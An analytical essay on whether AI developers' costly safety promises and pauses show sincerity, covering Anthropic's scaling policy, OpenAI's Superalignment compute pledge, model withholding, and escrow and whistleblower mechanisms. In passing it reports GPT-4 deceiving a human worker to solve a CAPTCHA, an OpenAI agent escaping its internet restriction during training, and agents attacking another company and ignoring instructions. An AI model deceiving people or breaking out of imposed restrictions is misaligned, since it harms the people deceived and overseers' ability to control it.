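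These are judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues published them in April 2025, before the year's later disputes over chips and distillation. There is some precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival, though. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States lost nothing, because locks on Soviet weapons would make it safer too. An American developer with a reliable way to stop its agents from breaking out of their tests would be in a similar position, and it could publish the method without asking Beijing to trust it.

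## What becomes of safety promises when keeping them grows expensive?

Several companies that now make audit offers made other safety promises years ago, so a rival or an official can check whether the companies kept them. In October 2023, CSET's *Decoding Intentions* took a similar approach in one case study, which compared OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with Anthropic's release of its first Claude model and found Anthropic's conduct the more convincing signal.

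### GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent at least six months testing and adjusting it before launching it in March 2023. It then published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's risks and how it tested for them. The card included some embarrassing results, such as a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. OpenAI therefore gave up time, money and perhaps a little of its reputation. Anthropic had a working Claude by the middle of 2022 but kept it off the market until March 2023, giving up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022.

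The CSET brief argued that ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed the system card, a careful technical document published a few months later. Competitors had hurried to release their own products, and the card did little to change how they saw OpenAI. Anthropic showed restraint by delaying Claude's release while others rushed. The brief classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue. That label seems generous, since an installment falls due whatever the sender does, and Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time by releasing Claude.

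The delay is also weaker evidence than it looked in 2023, because hardly anyone in 2022 knew what a chatbot would be worth. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. Giving up a fortune shows less about a company's priorities if the company doesn't realise it is doing so.

Helen Toner, one of the brief's three writers, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Altman complained to her that the criticism was damaging the company. That November she and other directors dismissed him, and she left the board after he returned a few days later. The brief's judgement might be more credible because a director gains little by praising a competitor, but it may also reflect a quarrel that had already begun.

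Later events weakened OpenAI's side of the comparison more. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft disclosed that its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version for five weeks, so part of the public had the model before anyone could read the card. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary compilation by EA Crux Project, reports that by 2025 OpenAI had cut the testing of some models from months to days and had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic held back a powerful model again in 2026, but it had not stayed behind its competitors, so its first delay was not a reliable sign that it would.

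### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development was likely to cause a catastrophe.

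Anthropic then loosened the pledge in two steps. In the October 2024 version, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

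Anthropic said it replaced its pledge because if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when everybody already knew that competitors might not pause. For more than two years the company got credit for a pledge that it then withdrew as the time to keep it approached. A more charitable reading is that it expected other developers or Congress to follow its example, and changed course when they didn't. Outsiders can't rule out either reading, and both could easily be true.

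A developer that can amend a promise can avoid the penalty for breaking it. In the earlier worked example, a developer loses 20 if auditors catch it breaking the terms. Suppose it can instead amend the terms openly and lose only 3, through a few days of criticism. The promise then binds the developer only while it would lose less than 3 by keeping it, however large the penalty for a breach. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that helps choose the directors, and no outsider had to agree.

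By coincidence, 24 February was also the day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use. In the same week, the company gave up one safety promise and risked a lot of revenue to keep another. Refusing Hegseth didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, whereas a long pause could have made it fall behind the frontier. Hegseth had also made his demand so openly that giving in would have looked like surrender, while Anthropic could choose when to revise its own policy and how to word the change.

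California's SB 53 offers another way to see which promises a company is confident of keeping. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with civil penalties for breaches. Anthropic wrote a framework for this purpose, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Zvi reproduces, said it was weaker than that policy and contained nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. Careful lawyers would advise any company to promise less when a court can enforce its promises, but a receiver can still learn something from the gap between the two documents.

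### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The promise was less generous than the 20% figure suggested, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total. The company also didn't say how much the team would get in any given year, so it could claim that most of the computing power would come later.

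Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised fifth of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The promise runs for four years, until July 2027, and OpenAI could say that other teams do alignment research. But it has never published an account of the computing power it set aside, the obvious way to show that it kept the promise.

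This is stronger evidence against sincerity than Anthropic's amendment, because Anthropic publicly announced that it was dropping its pledge, while OpenAI seems to have let its own lapse and left former staff to explain what had happened.

Yet OpenAI came top in August 2025, when researchers scored 16 companies on a different set of promises, the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. EA Crux Project gives OpenAI's score as 83%, against an average of 53%. The scores were based on what the companies had disclosed, which favors companies that are good at disclosing. Many of the commitments were also to things like publishing reports and inviting outside testers, which a large company can do without giving up much.

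A long record of keeping cheap promises is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Suppose a sincere developer keeps 95% of its cheap promises and an insincere one keeps 90%. An official who starts out 50% confident that a developer is sincere should be only about 66% confident after seeing it keep twelve of them. If a sincere developer would keep an expensive promise 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time, seeing a single expensive promise kept should raise the official's confidence from 50% to 80%.

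### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint in 2026 was probably withholding its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model, which it didn't intend to release to the public. The model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, according to Zvi in *AI #163*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could repair their software before other developers had a similar model.

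In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thought the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

An insincere company would have had several reasons to do much the same. If criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks, the victims would have sued and the government might have stepped in. A restricted launch also keeps competitors from training their models on the new model's answers, and withholding a model because it is too powerful is very good advertising. Restricting its best model didn't stop Anthropic's annual recurring revenue from rising from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April, though nobody knows how much more it would have earned with a general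 release.

Zvi added that Anthropic could have used the model itself to break into almost anything. Its decision not to is only somewhat reassuring about its character, since most companies avoid crimes that would put their executives in prison.

The length of the delay is better evidence. Fear of lawsuits would explain holding the model back while the worst flaws were unrepaired, but it explains less as partners repair them and competitors get close to releasing something comparable. To judge this, an outsider would need to know when the main repairs were finished and what Anthropic's sales staff were asking for in the meantime, and Anthropic hasn't had to disclose either.

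### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had attacked another company, so it is hard to tell caution from self-protection. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

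Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and says the company wanted to weigh the model's greater ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

The August pause is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company with no interest in safety would also have had strong reasons to stop. By then OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry over the Hugging Face attack, and another break-in would have been much harder to excuse. Pausing also made commercial sense, since few businesses want to give their passwords to an agent that ignores its instructions. OpenAI still had a new product to sell, because its flagship GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. The pause also lasted only two weeks, which is about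 the least a company could have done after such an incident.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI could presumably have sold a slightly unreliable model with a warning, as software companies often do. The news also came out through the Wall Street Journal rather than a company announcement, so publicity is a less likely motive, unless somebody at OpenAI arranged the leak. The decision suggests that in September the company's safety researchers could still stop a launch. OpenAI dismissed three of them the following month, which makes it harder to assume they still can.

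The case for OpenAI's sincerity would be stronger if it let someone else decide when to resume training. It said it would resume once it was confident of its additional safeguards, but its competitors can't see how much that confidence depends on expected sales.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

In the November essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His earlier reply to Calvin had listed as evidence the Mythos delay, the clash with the Pentagon, support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and a call in June for the government to have the power to block model releases.

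The most persuasive evidence of sincerity may be the filters Anthropic runs to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. The filters also block many harmless questions. Biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic loses customers every month as a result, and it could stop the losses at any time by quietly loosening the filters. Outsiders can check whether it has by asking Claude the same harmless biology questions every few weeks. An insincere company would also have a reason to keep the filters, because it would fear being blamed for an attack. But competitors presumably have that fear too, and by Amodei's account they have accepted more risk.

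Calvin also listed evidence to the contrary, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakened pause pledge, and a draft federal bill shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Lotz reported that by the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal law should mostly set minimum standards, with states free to go further.

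Zvi accepts that the acts on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme. But he argues that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act, including in ways the public couldn't see. In his response to the November essay, he repeats that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. If he is right, adding up the sacrifices will overstate the company's sincerity, because it would have made some of them anyway. An outsider can learn more from the cases where Anthropic had a free choice, and Amodei is probably one of the few people who could say which those were.

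### What Anthropic did in November

The essay came with voluntary steps beyond the training delay and the 14-day wait. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

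Moving the staff is the hardest of these steps to fake. An engineer who spends the winter on monitoring isn't making the next model more capable, and competitors would notice if the same people were soon publishing work on something else. Fixing security flaws is much weaker evidence of sincerity, since any company whose main asset is a file that thieves could copy would want to fix them anyway.

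Investors didn't treat the delay as a sacrifice, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that Monday, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $200 billion. If investors reward a company this much for slowing down, an insincere company would slow down too. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have been betting on those. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, so a large one-day move wasn't very surprising. And Amodei couldn't have known how investors would respond.

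The 14-day wait attracted the sharpest criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if disaster were six generations of Claude away, the waits would delay it by 84 days in total. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei wants a law that would impose a much longer wait, keeping a significantly more capable model out of research on its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

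Rough arithmetic suggests why Anthropic chose the shorter version. Suppose it finishes a frontier model every three months, and each makes research 20% faster than the last. Researchers would still have the older model during the wait, so waiting 14 days four times a year would set the company back by only about nine days of progress a year. A 90-day wait would last until the next model was nearly ready, so researchers would always be a generation behind, and the company would lose about two months of progress a year. By Amodei's estimate of how close the leading companies are, that could use up Anthropic's whole lead within a couple of years.

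One would expect a sacrifice of about nine days from a developer that wants to test a rule, but also from one that wants to look as if it is testing a rule. A receiver could learn more from what Anthropic does in January, when it has said it will extend the training delay if its safety work isn't good enough, because an extension would come after the initial publicity and under shareholders' scrutiny.

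Amodei made a larger promise almost in passing when he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi could find no explanation of how Anthropic would determine that AI couldn't be built safely, or why it would then stop. The promise depends on what the company itself believes, and with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, it has a strong incentive not to reach that conclusion.

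### Making a promise harder to drop

Receivers wouldn't have to guess so much about a developer's character if dropping the promise were expensive. Four devices could help.

| Device | What a breach would cost | Who would enforce it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | The deposit | Whoever holds the money, once an arbiter finds a breach | The deposit becomes trivial as the company grows |
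| A contract outsiders can enforce | Damages, or a court order to comply | The other party to the contract | The other party prefers not to sue |
| A pledge that starts when rivals join | Nothing until it starts, then whatever the members agree | The other members | One holdout stops it from ever starting |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | A better chance of suffering every other penalty | Employees, then a regulator or court | Staff stay silent, or make false claims |

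A developer could back a safety pledge with a deposit in escrow, which it would lose if caught breaking the pledge. The size of the deposit depends on how much the developer would gain by breaking the pledge and how likely it is to be caught. If breaking a pledge to delay a model would earn a developer $2 billion, and an evaluator would have a 40% chance of noticing, the deposit has to be more than $5 billion, because 40% of $5 billion is $2 billion. Anthropic could afford this after its share listing, but a smaller competitor might not.

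A company could deposit its own shares instead of cash, so the deposit would grow with the company. This would partly solve the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Amodei mentioned a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. A stake of that size would be worth about $65 billion at the valuation above. An outright gift doesn't bind Anthropic to anything, but the company could instead have put the shares in escrow and lost them only if it broke a stated promise.

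American coal mining shows how such a scheme can fail. Since 1977, mining companies have had to post bonds before they dig, which they get back after restoring the land. Regulators let some of the biggest companies guarantee the money themselves. When three of them went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of their bonds were backed only by their own guarantees. A third party would therefore have to hold an AI developer's deposit. An arbiter must also be able to judge whether the developer kept its promise. Computer logs might show whether Anthropic used a new model for research within 14 days, but no arbiter could easily say whether its alignment work was good enough by January.

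Members of the public usually can't sue over a promise in a blog post, because they aren't party to any agreement. A developer could make the same promise enforceable by putting it in a contract with a customer, an evaluator or a government. OpenAI did something like this in October 2025, when it needed California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring. It made commitments to the two states' attorneys general, including that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. Attorneys general have lawyers to enforce such commitments, answer to voters, and don't depend on OpenAI for business.

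A private customer is less likely to sue a supplier it depends on. It might also win very little, since courts generally award what the breach cost the customer, and a skipped safety test may have cost it nothing yet. American courts also tend to strike down contract terms that set damages far above any plausible loss, so it is hard to write an ordinary contract with a penalty large enough to deter a breach.

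Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, investors in a listed company of this kind, unlike the public, can sue over that duty if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. At the closing price on the day of the essay, that is fewer than 19,000 shares, which a determined group of critics could buy. They would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, but they might get to see some documents.

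A developer could promise to adopt the 90-day wait once named competitors had done so. Until then it would lose nothing, so the promise, like any offer that others are likely to refuse, is weak evidence of sincerity. The chance that the pledge takes effect depends heavily on how many developers must join. Suppose there are five leading developers, and each is independently 80% likely to sign. If the pledge requires all five, it has a 33% chance of taking effect. If any four are enough, the chance is 74%. The drawback of requiring only four is that the developer that stays out may be the most reckless one.

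Treaties have had both problems. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, still haven't. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries and by enough industrialised countries to cover 55% of that group's emissions, which let it take effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter.

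Companies would have to draft such a pledge with competition law in mind. But a chief executive could at least say what conditions would be enough for them to support a pause. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. A yes would not bind him, but it would make a later refusal more embarrassing.

Whistleblowers can make the other devices work by reporting what auditors miss. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of catching an insincere developer, which is too low to deter it in the original example. If ten employees know about the breach and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, the combined chance of exposure rises to about 41%, which is enough to deter the developer. If a reward raises each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the combined chance of exposure is about 72%.

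SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, and the American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. But nobody collects a fine when a company breaks a voluntary pledge, so there would be no money to share with informants. A developer could solve this by promising part of its escrow deposit to whoever proves a breach.

Employees often have a lot to lose by speaking up. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Even without such threats, an employee with $10 million in shares who expects a report to cut the share price by 10% would expect to lose $1 million by making it.

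Large rewards might lead an employee to misread an innocent record, or even to help cause a breach in order to report it. An insincere developer could also respond by telling fewer people what it is doing. In the example, if only two employees knew and each had a 3% chance of reporting, the chance of exposure would fall back to about 25%, and the insincere developer would again make the promise. Embedded evaluators might detect this secrecy, though, by asking why so few people had worked on something so important.
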